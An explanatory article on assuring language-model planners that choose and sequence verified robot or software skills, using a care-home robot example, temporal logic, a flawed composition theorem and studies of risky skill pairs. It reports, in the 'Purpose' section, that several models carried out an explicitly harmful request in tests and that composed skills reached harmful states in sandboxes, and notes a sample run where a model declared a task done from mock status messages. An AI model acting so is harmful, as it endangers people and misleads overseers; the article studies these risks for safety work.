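# Assuring the planner that selects and sequences verified skills

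## Skills, certificates and planners

Many robots and software agents work in two layers. The lower layer is a skill library, a set of reusable behaviours such as "drive to the lift" or "cancel this order". The upper layer is a planner, which chooses the skills to run, puts them in order and fills in their details. Since 2022 the planner has often been a large language model, because it can take requests in ordinary words. Engineers can test a single skill thoroughly, and sometimes prove things about it, but they usually have no comparable evidence for the planner. Quartey's doctoral dissertation at Brown University, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), calls the general problem a capability–assurance gap. A robot can finish most of its tasks, but its success rate does not establish that it kept every constraint on a particular run.

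For example, a robot in a care home might have four skills. GO drives it to a named place. PICK-CLEANER lifts a bottle of cleaning fluid from its shelf onto the cleaning trolley and leaves the gripper empty. WASH-GRIPPER rinses the gripper at the sink. SERVE-MEAL takes a tray from the food cart and sets it in front of a resident. The home's one rule is that after the robot handles the cleaner, it must not serve a meal until it has washed its gripper.

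### Skills as options

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the option is a standard way to describe a behaviour that lasts for many control steps. Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced it in 1999. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a version suited to certification, in which a skill is a tuple (I, E, T, π). The skill may start in any state in the entry set I and should end in a state in the exit set E. T limits the number of steps, and the policy π picks each low-level action from what the robot has observed so far. A run ends when the robot reaches E or when the time runs out, and only reaching E counts as success. This distinction matters because, as Quartey points out, a skill may also stop after a failure, so the fact that it has stopped is not evidence that it had the intended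 effect.

Nothing in the tuple requires a body. Programmers know the entry set as a precondition and the exit set as a postcondition, and a software tool fits the same four slots:

| Part | WASH-GRIPPER | CANCEL-ORDER, a software tool |
|---|---|---|
| Entry set | Robot at the sink, gripper empty | Order exists, kitchen has not started it |
| Exit set | No cleaner left on the gripper | Order cancelled, kitchen screen updated |
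| Time limit | 90 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Policy | Learned arm controller | The function's code |

*VASO* (2026), a framework for skills that a program can check against formal rules, likewise allows the low-level behaviours to be either calls to other software or paths for a robot to follow. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, uses the word "skill" more broadly, for any validated piece of experience that an agent stores for reuse, including a written note on when to apply a repair. Such a note has no policy, so there is nothing to certify until an agent reads it and acts.

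### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a claim of roughly this form: from any entry state, the skill reaches an exit state in time with probability at least p, without entering a bad state on the way. With B for the set of bad states,

P(reach E within T steps, avoiding B | start in s, follow π) ≥ p, for every s in I.

Neary and colleagues write the inequality without B. In their running example, an agent crosses a labyrinth with lava in some of its rooms, and touching the lava counts as failure. With p = 0.95, up to one run in twenty may fail, and the bound doesn't distinguish harmless timeouts from runs that end in the lava. A care home that can accept one unfinished wash in twenty, but not one splash of hot water in twenty, needs two separate bounds.

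The condition "for every s in I" is demanding because the guarantee has to hold even from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues grant that nobody can know that worst-case probability exactly, so they estimate it from rollouts, which are trial runs of the policy from different entry states. About 300 successes in a row rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but only for the mixture of starting states that the testers sampled. If the gripper arrives at the sink at one awkward angle once in a thousand starts, and the wash fails every time it does, 300 random trials have about a 74% chance of missing the problem.

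Proof avoids the sampling problem but has its own assumptions. Both kinds of certificate hold only for a particular model of the world, set of start states and property. If the cleaner in the simulator rinses off faster than the real fluid, p applies only to the simulator. If the planner calls WASH-GRIPPER while the gripper still holds a tray, the run starts outside I and the certificate does not apply. The property can also be wrong. Had the engineers defined the exit set as "thirty seconds under running water", the certificate would not have shown that the gripper was clean. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a cup-washing robot's successful motions do not establish that the cup is clean, and that cleanliness needs its own observable criterion.

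The same qualification applies to guarantees about whole plans. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a method for checking a robot's plan while a language model is still generating it, limits its guarantee to the task description it receives. The guarantee does not cover facts missing from that description, errors in grounding (linking words and symbols to real objects and sensor readings), or failures of perception and physical execution.

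### Traces and temporal logic

A skill's certificate concerns one run of one skill. The home's rule concerns the order of several, so a precise statement of it has to refer to the trace, the record of states and skill calls that one execution produces. Let each step of the trace be one skill call, and label each step with the propositions, or true-or-false statements, that hold there. Three are enough for the rule:

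- *handled* holds wherever PICK-CLEANER ran, successfully or not, since a fumbled bottle can leak on the gripper as well.
- *washed* holds only where WASH-GRIPPER ended in its exit set.
- *serve* holds wherever SERVE-MEAL started.

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, extends "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) with operators for time:

- **X** (next): **X** *washed* means that the next call is a successful wash.
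- **F** (eventually): **F** *serve* means that the robot starts to serve a meal now or at some later step.
- **G** (always): **G** ¬*handled* means that the robot never handles the cleaner at all.
- **U** (until): ¬*serve* **U** *washed* means that a successful wash does come, and that the robot serves nothing before it.

Formulas in this language are easy to get slightly wrong. Quartey gives the example **F**(*kitchen* ∧ **F** *fridge*), where ∧ means "and". This formula is looser than the instruction it appears to express, "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". It allows an extra visit to the fridge before the kitchen, and it is satisfied if both propositions hold at a single moment.

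The care-home rule has a trap of its own. The obvious formula is **G**(*handled* → (¬*serve* **U** *washed*)). But **U** obliges the wash to happen, so a robot that shelves the cleaner and then stays on its charger for good would violate the formula without having broken the home's rule. Logicians have a weaker operator for this, **W**, "weak until": *a* **W** *b* holds if *a* **U** *b* holds, or if *a* simply holds forever. The rule is therefore

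**G**(*handled* → (¬*serve* **W** *washed*)).

This is a safety property, a requirement whose violation always shows in a finite stretch of the trace. If the robot runs GO to the storeroom, PICK-CLEANER, GO to the dining room, SERVE-MEAL, it breaks the rule at the fourth call, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. **F** *serve* is a liveness property. No finite trace can violate it, because the robot may still serve the meal later. Engineers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "A meal by step 20" is a safety property, because at step 20 it is clear whether the robot has missed the deadline. The time limit T sets the same kind of deadline inside a skill.

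As Quartey notes, a run without violations cannot establish that something bad will never happen. A robot that stays on its charger also keeps the home's rule but does nothing useful, so researchers score safety and usefulness separately. *SLoSa* (2026), a project to train small language models as robot planners, defines a plan as executable if each skill's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and safe if the resulting trajectory meets the constraints. The plan counts as a success only if it also reaches the goal.

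### What the planner decides

Suppose a carer tells the robot, "Get table four sorted before lunch." The planner must first infer a goal, since "sorted" could mean cleared, cleaned or served. It then chooses skills, their order and their arguments, such as which table and which resident's tray. A wrong argument can do as much damage as a wrong skill. For example, SERVE-MEAL may run without error and fully satisfy its certificate, yet bring a diabetic resident someone else's pudding. The planner must also decide when to stop and whether to retry a failed call or make a new plan. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) gives a similar account of agentic robotics, in which a model breaks down a goal, selects skills, inspects their outcomes and revises the plan as the scene changes.

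With a fixed script, an engineer makes nearly all of these decisions in advance. Colleagues can read the script line by line, and the robot can do only what the engineer foresaw.

A search-based planner puts the sequence together at run time from a symbolic description of the skills. In the classic notation, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, a state is a set of true facts. Each skill has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. A skill is available when the state contains all its preconditions, and the next state is

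(current state minus deleted facts) plus added facts.

The planner searches for a sequence of skills that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Suppose the engineers make "gripper clean" a precondition of SERVE-MEAL, and have PICK-CLEANER delete it and WASH-GRIPPER add it. Every valid plan that picks up the cleaner and later serves a meal will then include a wash in between. If they forget the precondition, a search for the shortest plan will omit the wash.

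A language model needs no such description. It takes the request and a list of skills as input and generates text, one token at a time, that names the next skill or a whole plan. Because it works this way, it can handle "sorted", but its output carries no guarantee. Quartey writes that the probability of a token sequence "is not a proof that the translation preserves the user's meaning".

### Language models that choose skills

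*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, which made the idea work on a robot with skills it had already learned. A language model scores each skill's description for how useful it would be as the next step, and a learned value function estimates whether the skill can succeed from the current state. The robot multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product and repeats. In the care home, the language model might give SERVE-MEAL 0.6 and GO 0.3. With no tray in reach, the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot runs GO to find the food cart. The value function resembles the certificate's p, but it is an estimate with no bound. Neither factor tests compliance with the home's rule about what the gripper touched earlier.

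*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* also reports that a better language model was enough to improve the robot's performance. This complicates assurance, because the behaviour of the whole system changed while every skill stayed the same.

Later in 2022, Inner Monologue added feedback, so that the model received a text report on the scene or on the last skill's success before it chose again. In Code as Policies, the model instead wrote a Python program that included loops, geometry and calls to perception and control functions. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, these programs succeeded 80% of the time on long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, against 64% for a planner that worked in plain language. A person or a checking tool can also read a program before the robot moves, whereas a planner that picks one skill at a time leaves only a record of choices it has already made.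 But writing the whole program in advance can lower the success rate. In one comparison in the same survey, a program written in advance succeeded in 24% of trials, while agents that used the same tools but decided after every call succeeded in 56%.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, is a current system of the step-by-step kind. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a vision-language model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the planner works out the steps of a task, coordinates with a second model that turns images and words into motor commands, follows progress and corrects itself when a step fails. Tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The layers can change separately. In November the company introduced a new motor model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as its most capable.

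Google's developer guide *Task orchestration* shows how little information the planner needs about a skill. In its example, ER 2 has to put a blue block into an orange bowl using two functions, one to move the arm and one to open or close the gripper. Each function has a name, a one-line description and typed arguments, but no entry or exit conditions. The model chooses the calls, their order and the coordinates, making nine calls in the sample run. The loop ends when the model stops calling functions or after fifteen rounds. Because the robot is a mock-up, the code returns "success" for every call and sends no new picture, and the model's final message states that the block is in the bowl. A real installation would return real results, but the model would still decide when to stop, and the sample shows that it can declare a task complete based on status messages alone.

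Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models in safety-critical applications such as healthcare, so the system is not intended for work like the care-home robot's.

There is reason to hope that a robot built from verified skills will be safe as a whole. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) proves that a plan composed of verified plans also satisfies the safety specifications, and demonstrates this on an outdoor robot that performs verified driving manoeuvres in sequence. Suppose engineers verify GO, PICK-CLEANER, WASH-GRIPPER and SERVE-MEAL just as carefully, and each skill receives a certificate with p = 0.999. A language model still decides which skills to call and when, which leaves open what the certificates establish about the robot as a whole.

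## Why verified skills do not make a verified system

Suppose the certificates are perfect and every skill reaches its exit set from every entry state with probability 1, so there are no small failure rates to compound over a long plan. The care-home robot can still break its hygiene rule without any skill failing.

An engineer who checks the rule one skill at a time will find that all four skills pass. GO and WASH-GRIPPER involve neither the cleaner nor a meal. PICK-CLEANER makes *handled* true, but its run ends before the robot serves anything. SERVE-MEAL makes *serve* true, but when it runs alone, the robot has not handled the cleaner, so the rule requires nothing. If the planner calls PICK-CLEANER and then SERVE-MEAL, however, the trace (leaving out the drive between them) is {*handled*}{*serve*}, which breaks the rule at the second step.

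The rule depends on one fact about the past: whether the robot has handled the cleaner since its last successful wash. If it has, call the gripper suspect. The effect of each skill then depends on the state in which it starts:

| Skill | Gripper clean at the start | Gripper suspect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GO | Stays clean | Stays suspect |
| PICK-CLEANER | Becomes suspect | Stays suspect |
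| WASH-GRIPPER, if it succeeds | Stays clean | Becomes clean |
| SERVE-MEAL | Stays clean | Breaks the rule |

An engineer who starts every test with a fresh robot tests only the cases in the left column. The only failure is in the right column, and whether that column applies when a meal is due depends on which skills the planner called earlier.

Adding "gripper clean" to SERVE-MEAL's entry set makes the certificate accurate, because it no longer covers the bad cell, but does not stop the planner from calling the skill there. The engineers also have to know the rule before they write the entry set. If the home decides next year that the robot must not serve meals in a room where someone is asleep, the old certificate is no evidence that the skill follows the new rule, even though the skill's code has not changed.

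Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. In *Composing Specifications*, from the early 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport pointed out that an interactive system behaves properly only if its environment does, so its specification should guarantee a property only under an assumption about the environment. For SERVE-MEAL, the environment includes whatever the robot did earlier in the day. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, says that when a system built from components fails, the usual cause is that the components interact in ways the designers did not intend or got wrong. He recommends partitioning the system to remove unintended interactions and verifying the intended ones. The two care-home skills interact through a shared gripper, so a second gripper kept for cleaning would separate them. But engineers can't duplicate everything that two skills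 share, which usually includes the battery, the floor and the people in the room.

### The composition theorem

The theorem about sequences of verified plans in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* seems to rule the problem out, and according to the accompanying text, the order of the plans makes no difference. PICK-CLEANER and SERVE-MEAL are both one-call plans that satisfy the hygiene rule. So either the example breaks one of the theorem's assumptions or the theorem is flawed.

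The paper represents a plan as a set of states with transitions between them. Each state's label covers both the sensor readings and what the robot is doing. A bad prefix is a finite opening of a trace that already violates the safety property, such as {*handled*}{*serve*}. Joining plan 1 to plan 2 adds transitions from states of plan 1 to starting states of plan 2.

There are two assumptions. The parts assumption is that each plan satisfies the property when it runs alone. The join assumption concerns the handover from a state q of plan 1 to a starting state q′ of plan 2. Write L₁(q) and L₂(q′) for the labels of these states. For every history h that is not a bad prefix,

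h L₁(q) L₂(q′) is not a bad prefix either.

In words, if nothing has gone wrong so far, nothing goes wrong during the handover.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the joined plan has a trace with a bad prefix, and write this trace as

ψ₁ L₁(q) L₂(q′) ψ₂,

where ψ₁ comes from plan 1 and ψ₂ is the rest of the run, from plan 2. Since plan 1 is safe, ψ₁ contains no bad prefix. By the join assumption, adding the two labels at the handover does not create one. Since plan 2 is safe, ψ₂ contains no bad prefix. The paper concludes that the whole trace has none, which contradicts the supposition.

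The mistake is in this last step. Because ψ₂ contains no bad prefix, it is harmless as a trace with nothing before it, but the proof needs it to be harmless after everything plan 1 did. The join assumption covers any history before the handover, but only up to plan 2's first label. Neither assumption therefore rules out a violation that begins in plan 1 and is complete only at plan 2's second label or later.

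The care home supplies an exact counterexample. In the paper's construction, every plan begins in a state where the robot has not yet acted, so its first label contains no action. The two plans therefore have these traces:

- PICK-CLEANER: { }{*handled*}
- SERVE-MEAL: { }{*serve*}

Each satisfies the hygiene rule alone, so the parts assumption holds. For the join assumption, take any history that has not broken the rule and add {*handled*} and then { }. The robot serves nothing in those two steps, so it cannot break the rule during them, and the join assumption holds as well. Yet the joined trace is

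{ }{*handled*}{ }{*serve*},

which breaks the rule at the fourth label. The example does not depend on the empty first label. If SERVE-MEAL began directly with {*serve*}, the join assumption would fail and the theorem would not apply, as it should not. But a plan that began with GO and then served the meal would satisfy the join assumption again, and the combined run would still break the rule.

The paper goes on to extend the theorem by induction from two plans to any number, which repeats the gap at every join.

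The argument is sound, though, for properties that look at most one step back. A violation of such a property always shows in a single label or in two neighbouring labels. Every neighbouring pair in the joined trace lies inside plan 1, inside plan 2 or across the handover. The parts assumption covers the pairs inside the plans, and the join assumption covers the pair at the handover.

All the rules that the paper tests are in this class. The main one, for an outdoor driving robot, is

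**G**(*pedestrian* → **X** ¬*publish velocity*),

which means that after seeing a pedestrian the robot must not send a drive command at the next step. There are similar rules for cars and stop signs, and for a robot dog that must not walk on after seeing a person. Another rule lets an indoor robot ask for help with a backpack only when a person and the backpack are both present, so it concerns a single moment. The empty first label is useful here: a plan that has only just started has not yet sent a drive command, so the handover itself cannot break the pedestrian rule. (This reading limits the join assumption to histories that plan 1 can really produce. Taken literally, the assumption also covers imaginary histories in which a pedestrian appears just before plan 1's last drive command, and then even the pedestrian rule fails it.)

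The outdoor robot followed these rules throughout its drive, which is a fair demonstration of the part of the theorem that holds. The drive could not have exposed the gap, because none of the rules required the robot to remember anything for longer than one step.

Engineers can extend the method to rules with a longer but fixed memory by checking every stretch of that length that crosses a join. No fixed length is enough for the hygiene rule, since the robot may visit any number of rooms between the cleaner and the meal. Engineers would have to verify each plan from both columns of the table above, then follow the table along the sequence to see whether a meal ever starts with a suspect gripper. This is far less work than verifying the joined program from scratch, but it is still a check on the plan, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to make such a check unnecessary.

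The November 2025 revision of *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* keeps the claim and states it more broadly in its abstract, saying that "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs will also satisfy the safety specifications". For safety specifications in general, the care-home sequence refutes that sentence, whatever its proof. Relying on the theorem, the researchers fine-tune a language model to write safe sub-programs and never train it on whole programs, which halves the training time. This is a real saving for rules like the pedestrian one, but under the hygiene rule, a model trained this way would receive full marks for PICK-CLEANER and for SERVE-MEAL and learn nothing about washing in between.

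### Skills that are dangerous together

In the hygiene case, the robot can safely have both skills as long as the planner puts a wash between them. Other pairs of skills are unsafe for the robot to have together. Suppose the home adds OPEN-DOOR, which opens the street door for deliveries, and GUIDE, which walks a resident to a named place. Without OPEN-DOOR, the robot can't take anyone outside, and without GUIDE, an open door is little danger to a resident who can't walk unaided. With both skills, the robot can leave a resident with dementia on the pavement, and it makes little difference which skill runs first.

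Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this kind of interaction to three elements. Let u₁ be the ability to open the street door, u₂ the ability to lead a resident and f a resident outside alone, which the home forbids. There is one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f.

Whoever has everything on the left of a rule can obtain what is on the right. Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if applying the rules to it repeatedly never produces a forbidden element. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule needs both u₁ and u₂, but their union {u₁, u₂} is unsafe. This illustrates Spera's theorem that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

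No smaller example exists, because it takes three elements to have two harmless capabilities and a separate forbidden one. The rule must also have at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the parts, and an auditor could find every danger by tracing what each capability leads to on its own.

Spera concludes that an architecture which validates its components separately has no formal guarantee of safety as a whole, however carefully engineers design the parts. This is true if "no guarantee" means that none follows automatically. The pedestrian rule shows that some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new. Logicians know it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine individually modest permissions for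 decades. The paper's contribution is to state it for AI agents and to work out how hard it is to compute which sets are unsafe.

A set has no order, which limits what the model can express. Spera assumes that a system never loses a capability, so adding a skill to an unsafe set can never make the set safe. Suppose the engineers encode the hygiene problem this way, with a contaminated meal as the forbidden element. A library with PICK-CLEANER and SERVE-MEAL then counts as unsafe. It still counts as unsafe if they add WASH-GRIPPER, even though the robot could then do both jobs and keep the rule. The household would have to give up one of two useful skills to solve a problem that a better plan would avoid.

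Spera also looked for joint dependencies in recorded tool use. Of 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one (47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG). Such dependencies can be harmless. In Spera's example, a travel-booking system needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can work out the best price. The figure is evidence that steps with several joint conditions are common in agents' work, but it does not estimate how often the thing they enable is forbidden.

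The 42.6% figure also needs some caution. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand and agreed well with each other (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Spera grants that the rule may still over- or undercount. Replications on two further benchmarks were still pending when the paper appeared. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a note on the title page discloses a provisional patent on the paper's methods for verifying the safety of modular AI systems. This commercial interest matters little for the three-element theorem, which anyone can check by hand, but it is a stronger reason to wait for the replications before relying on the 42.6% figure.

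### Counting risky pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a framework, SkillReact, to measure how often harmless-looking skills in a real collection combine into something forbidden. They took the skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for software agents. A skill there is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. None of these skills has a certificate like the care-home robot's.

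SkillReact assigns each skill some of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, using stored credentials or starting other programs. It then checks these capabilities against ten forbidden patterns. The most common pattern combines reading files with sending data out, which could let an agent leak private documents. A skill passes if its own capabilities complete none of the patterns, and a pair is flagged if the two skills pass separately but complete a pattern together. Wang and colleagues assume that all installed skills share one session with no isolation between them, and they note that permission prompts or isolation would lower the risk in practice.

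| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Skills analysed | 1,520 |
| Skills that pass alone | 651 |
| Pairs of passing skills | 211,575 |
| Flagged pairs | 47,075 (22.25% of pairs) |
| Pattern hits in those pairs | 78,878 |
| Hits that are real risks, estimated from an audit | about 14,400 (18.2% of hits) |

There are more hits than flagged pairs because one pair can complete several patterns.

The 22.25% is an upper bound on what this scanner can find, as Wang and colleagues say. The scanner searches code and documentation for strings that suggest a capability, so a sentence like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels agreed moderately with the scanner's for sending data over the network, but hardly better than chance for reading files. Since the most common pattern requires both capabilities, many of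 its matches were bound to be false.

To estimate how many hits were real risks, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 from each of the ten patterns, 200 in all. Two language models from different companies judged each hit, and a person then reviewed every case. The share of real risks ranged from 5% for the rarest pattern to 45% for one kind of privilege escalation. Weighting the patterns by how common they are gives an overall share of 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The leak pattern makes up 43% of all hits, but the reviewer confirmed only two of its 20 sampled cases. One more or one fewer confirmed case would have changed the overall estimate by about two percentage points.

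The 18.2% is a share of hits, not of all pairs. Each risky pair has at least one real hit, so there cannot be more risky pairs than real hits, and the estimate for pairs is at most 6.78%. If a pair's hits are usually all real or all false, the estimate is 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs. Someone who installed twenty of the passing skills at random would have 190 pairs, and at 4.05% about eight of those pairs would carry a real risk. People don't choose skills at random, so the figure for an actual user could be higher or lower.

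The human judgement behind these numbers came from one reviewer, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the reviewer never overruled them when they did. That might mean two agreeing models are reliable, or that the reviewer tended to follow them. Wang and colleagues name this bias and call for a second reviewer who works blind. The sample of skills is also incomplete. The registry listed 5,128 entries, but most downloads failed. When the team retried 286 of the failures, nearly all worked, so the cause was mostly faulty tooling, but nobody knows whether the missing skills resemble the 1,520 in the sample.

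Even so, the result does not depend on the exact percentage. Every one of these pairs would get through a check that looks at one skill at a time, because both skills pass it. Wang and colleagues built a check that compares a new skill with every installed skill in under a millisecond, but it uses the same scanner, so about four in five of its pattern hits would be false alarms.

### Purpose

Suppose a woman comes to take her father to lunch and asks the robot to open the street door and bring him there. An hour later, a stranger makes the same request. The robot calls the same skills in the same order, and every skill ends in its exit set.

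This problem differs from those above because neither reordering nor removing skills solves it. The hygiene violation is a problem of order, and the planner can avoid it by washing the gripper before it serves the meal. The resident on the pavement is a problem of combination, which the home can prevent by removing OPEN-DOOR or GUIDE. But no other sequence of the two skills makes the stranger's request acceptable, and removing a skill would spoil the daughter's lunch as well. The stranger's case differs from the daughter's in the purpose of the calls and whose request they serve. The engineers can add a proposition for this to the specification, say *authorised*, but then something has to decide when it is true.

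Purpose also covers milder cases. When SERVE-MEAL brings a resident someone else's pudding, the skill library and the order of the skills are both fine, and the only error is the planner's choice of resident.

In SkillReact, Wang and colleagues gave nine language models the same explicitly harmful request, with the same three pairs of skills installed each time, in nine trials per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued every command in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the first part of the request in eight trials but never the decisive part, and refused once. For the six models from other companies, the researchers judged only whether the written reply complied. Three complied every time, and one complied fully only once. The skills were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the differences between models.

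A control experiment then varied the skills and kept the request fixed. The six models from other companies received the request three times under each condition. With no skills installed, they complied in 17 of 18 trials. They complied in 11 with the risky pair installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 or 12 with either skill from the risky pair alone. If the combination had prompted the behaviour, compliance should have been highest with the risky pair.

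Eighteen trials from six models are too few to conclude that installing skills makes a model more cautious, but they make it unlikely that the pair was the main cause. Wang and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the installed skills determine what an agent can do, while the model determines what it does. Certificates and audits of the library cover only what the agent can do.

However, a skill library determines what the planner can do only if the planner has no way around it. In the trials with Claude, the models could use a general command line, through which an agent can attempt almost anything. If models comply with a request just as readily when no skills are installed, the request did not depend on the skills.

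The control also leaves out a more worrying case, in which the user asks for something innocent and the agent assembles the harmful combination on its own. It tested only an open request for harm, on models whose replies could have no effect. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran agents in sandboxes and counted a trial only if the simulated environment was harmed. In the part of their benchmark where one skill's output becomes another's target, composed skills reached a harmful state in 33.6% of trials, compared with almost none when the skills ran in isolation. This does not contradict the control, because where the harm needs both skills, an agent with only one cannot cause it, however willing it is.

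Xie and colleagues have a formula that keeps the two influences apart. The risk r of a particular path through the skills is

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given situation, and q is the probability that taking it leads to harm. SkillReact's count of pairs concerns q, since it identifies combinations that could do damage if an agent used them. Its control concerns a. In the care home, q is easy to find for the sequence PICK-CLEANER, GO, SERVE-MEAL. It is 1, because the sequence breaks the hygiene rule every time. The risk is therefore just a, the probability that the planner chooses that sequence, and none of the certificates on the four skills puts any limit on it.

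## Planners computed from a model of the skills

Engineers can calculate the planner's choices from a model that lists a finite number of situations, the skills available in each, and the probability that each skill succeeds. Given a goal, an algorithm works out which skill to run in every situation, and the same calculation gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. Neary and colleagues do this for learned skills. The care-home robot's certificates already contain most of the information their method requires: entry sets, exit sets, time limits and the success probability p.

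### Turning certificates into a plan

Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each action's outcomes. Each skill is one action. Each state represents all the situations in which the same set of skills can start, except for two special states, one for reaching the goal and one for failure. When the planner calls a skill, the model moves to that skill's successor state with probability p and to the failure state with probability 1 − p. The model cannot leave the failure state, so the run stops as soon as any skill runs out of time.

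This only works if every skill has exactly one successor state. Neary and colleagues therefore require the library to be composable, which means that any two skills i and j satisfy

Eᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ or Eᵢ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅.

In words, skill j can start either from every state in which skill i may end, or from none of them.

The care-home library breaks this condition. When GO drives to the food cart, its exit set is "robot at the cart", whatever is on the gripper. SERVE-MEAL's corrected entry set is "robot at the cart, gripper clean". The two sets overlap, but GO can also end at the cart with a suspect gripper, so the model does not determine whether SERVE-MEAL is available. The engineers can fix this by entering GO twice. GO-CLEAN starts and ends with a clean gripper, GO-SUSPECT starts and ends with a suspect one, and both run the same controller with the same p. The model then has two states for the cart,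 and SERVE-MEAL is available only in the one with the clean gripper, so no plan the algorithm can produce will break the hygiene rule.

The state therefore has to include the history that matters, which the theorem about joined plans in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* failed to ensure. But the composability condition does not catch a forgotten precondition. If "gripper clean" is missing from SERVE-MEAL's entry set, the library is composable without further changes.

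The main theorem holds for any plan μ computed in the model. If every skill succeeds with probability at least p from every one of its entry states, then

P(robot reaches the goal under μ) ≥ P(model reaches the goal under μ).

The probability that three skills in a row all succeed is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given how the first ended, times the probability that the third succeeds given everything before it. However the earlier skills ended, composability ensures that the robot starts the next skill inside its entry set, where the certificate guarantees that skill i succeeds with probability at least pᵢ. The product is therefore at least p₁p₂p₃. The proof does not assume that failures are independent, because each certificate covers any entry state the previous skill may produce.

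The best plan is the route through the model with the largest product of probabilities. A shortest-path algorithm can find it if each skill's length is set to −log p, where p is that skill's probability.

### Dividing a target among the skills

Suppose the robot has to fetch the cleaner, wash its gripper and serve a meal. The drives never fail, and each of the other three skills succeeds with probability 0.98. The bound is 0.98³ = 0.941. If the home wants 0.95, these certificates are not good enough, and each skill has to reach the cube root of 0.95, about 0.983. Longer plans are much more demanding:

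| Skills in the plan | Bound if each has 0.98 | Bound if each has 0.99 | Needed from each for 0.95 overall | Successes in a row to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.983 | about 175 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.990 | about 290 |
| 20 | 0.668 | 0.818 | 0.997 | about 1,170 |

The last column is for 95% confidence in one skill at a time. Being 95% confident in all twenty at once takes more trials.

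Neary and colleagues use an optimiser to choose the split. Its variables are the p values and the expected number of times the plan runs each skill. It searches for the smallest total of the p values that still allows some plan to meet the target. For three untrained skills on a single route, the answer is an equal split. If SERVE-MEAL is stuck at 0.97, the optimiser fixes it there and sets the requirement for the other two at 0.990 each. If SERVE-MEAL is stuck at 0.94, no split can work, and the home needs another route to a served meal or a lower target.

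Retries would help. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, two attempts both fail only once in 2,500 tries, provided the first failure leaves the robot in the entry set. But the model treats failure as final because a wash that times out may leave the gripper jammed under the tap, where no skill can start. To include retries, engineers would have to add and certify a recovery skill that can start from such states.

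### The labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method on their labyrinth, a grid with 1,600 states and twelve skills, most of which cross a room. The whole system had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. Each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one, which could send the agent into nearby lava.

The shortest route went straight through the lava rooms and used four skills. The optimiser required a success rate of nearly 1.00 from two of them and about 0.97 from the other two, and the system trained only these four. The skill for the upper lava room reached only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps, so no plan through that room could meet the target, even if every other skill were perfect. The optimiser switched to a detour of five skills that avoided the lava and required 0.99 from each, which gives 0.99⁵ = 0.951 overall. Once all five skills had reached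 0.99, the plan's predicted success rate passed 0.95. Throughout training, the measured success rate stayed close to the model's prediction.

The same thing happened when the agent saw only small images of its surroundings. The lava skill reached 0.94 and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole task, a shortfall of four percentage points, so the system changed its route. A language model that picks skills one at a time, as in SayCan, has no comparable number to act on.

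Splitting the task also reduced training from about thirty million steps for a single policy covering the whole grid to fewer than two million for the separate skills. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because only their system received the entry and exit conditions.

They then built four labyrinths by arranging the same six rooms in different ways, and the agent had to roll a ball through each one to the goal. In the second labyrinth, the planner reused two skills from the first and trained one more. In the fourth, it needed no training. It found a plan and calculated that the plan met the 0.95 requirement before the ball entered the labyrinth. People hope for this kind of reuse from verified skills, and here the benefit extends to the planner. It depends on the rooms being identical. A care-home company could carry its certificate for WASH-GRIPPER over to a second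 home only if the sink there behaved like the one in the first.

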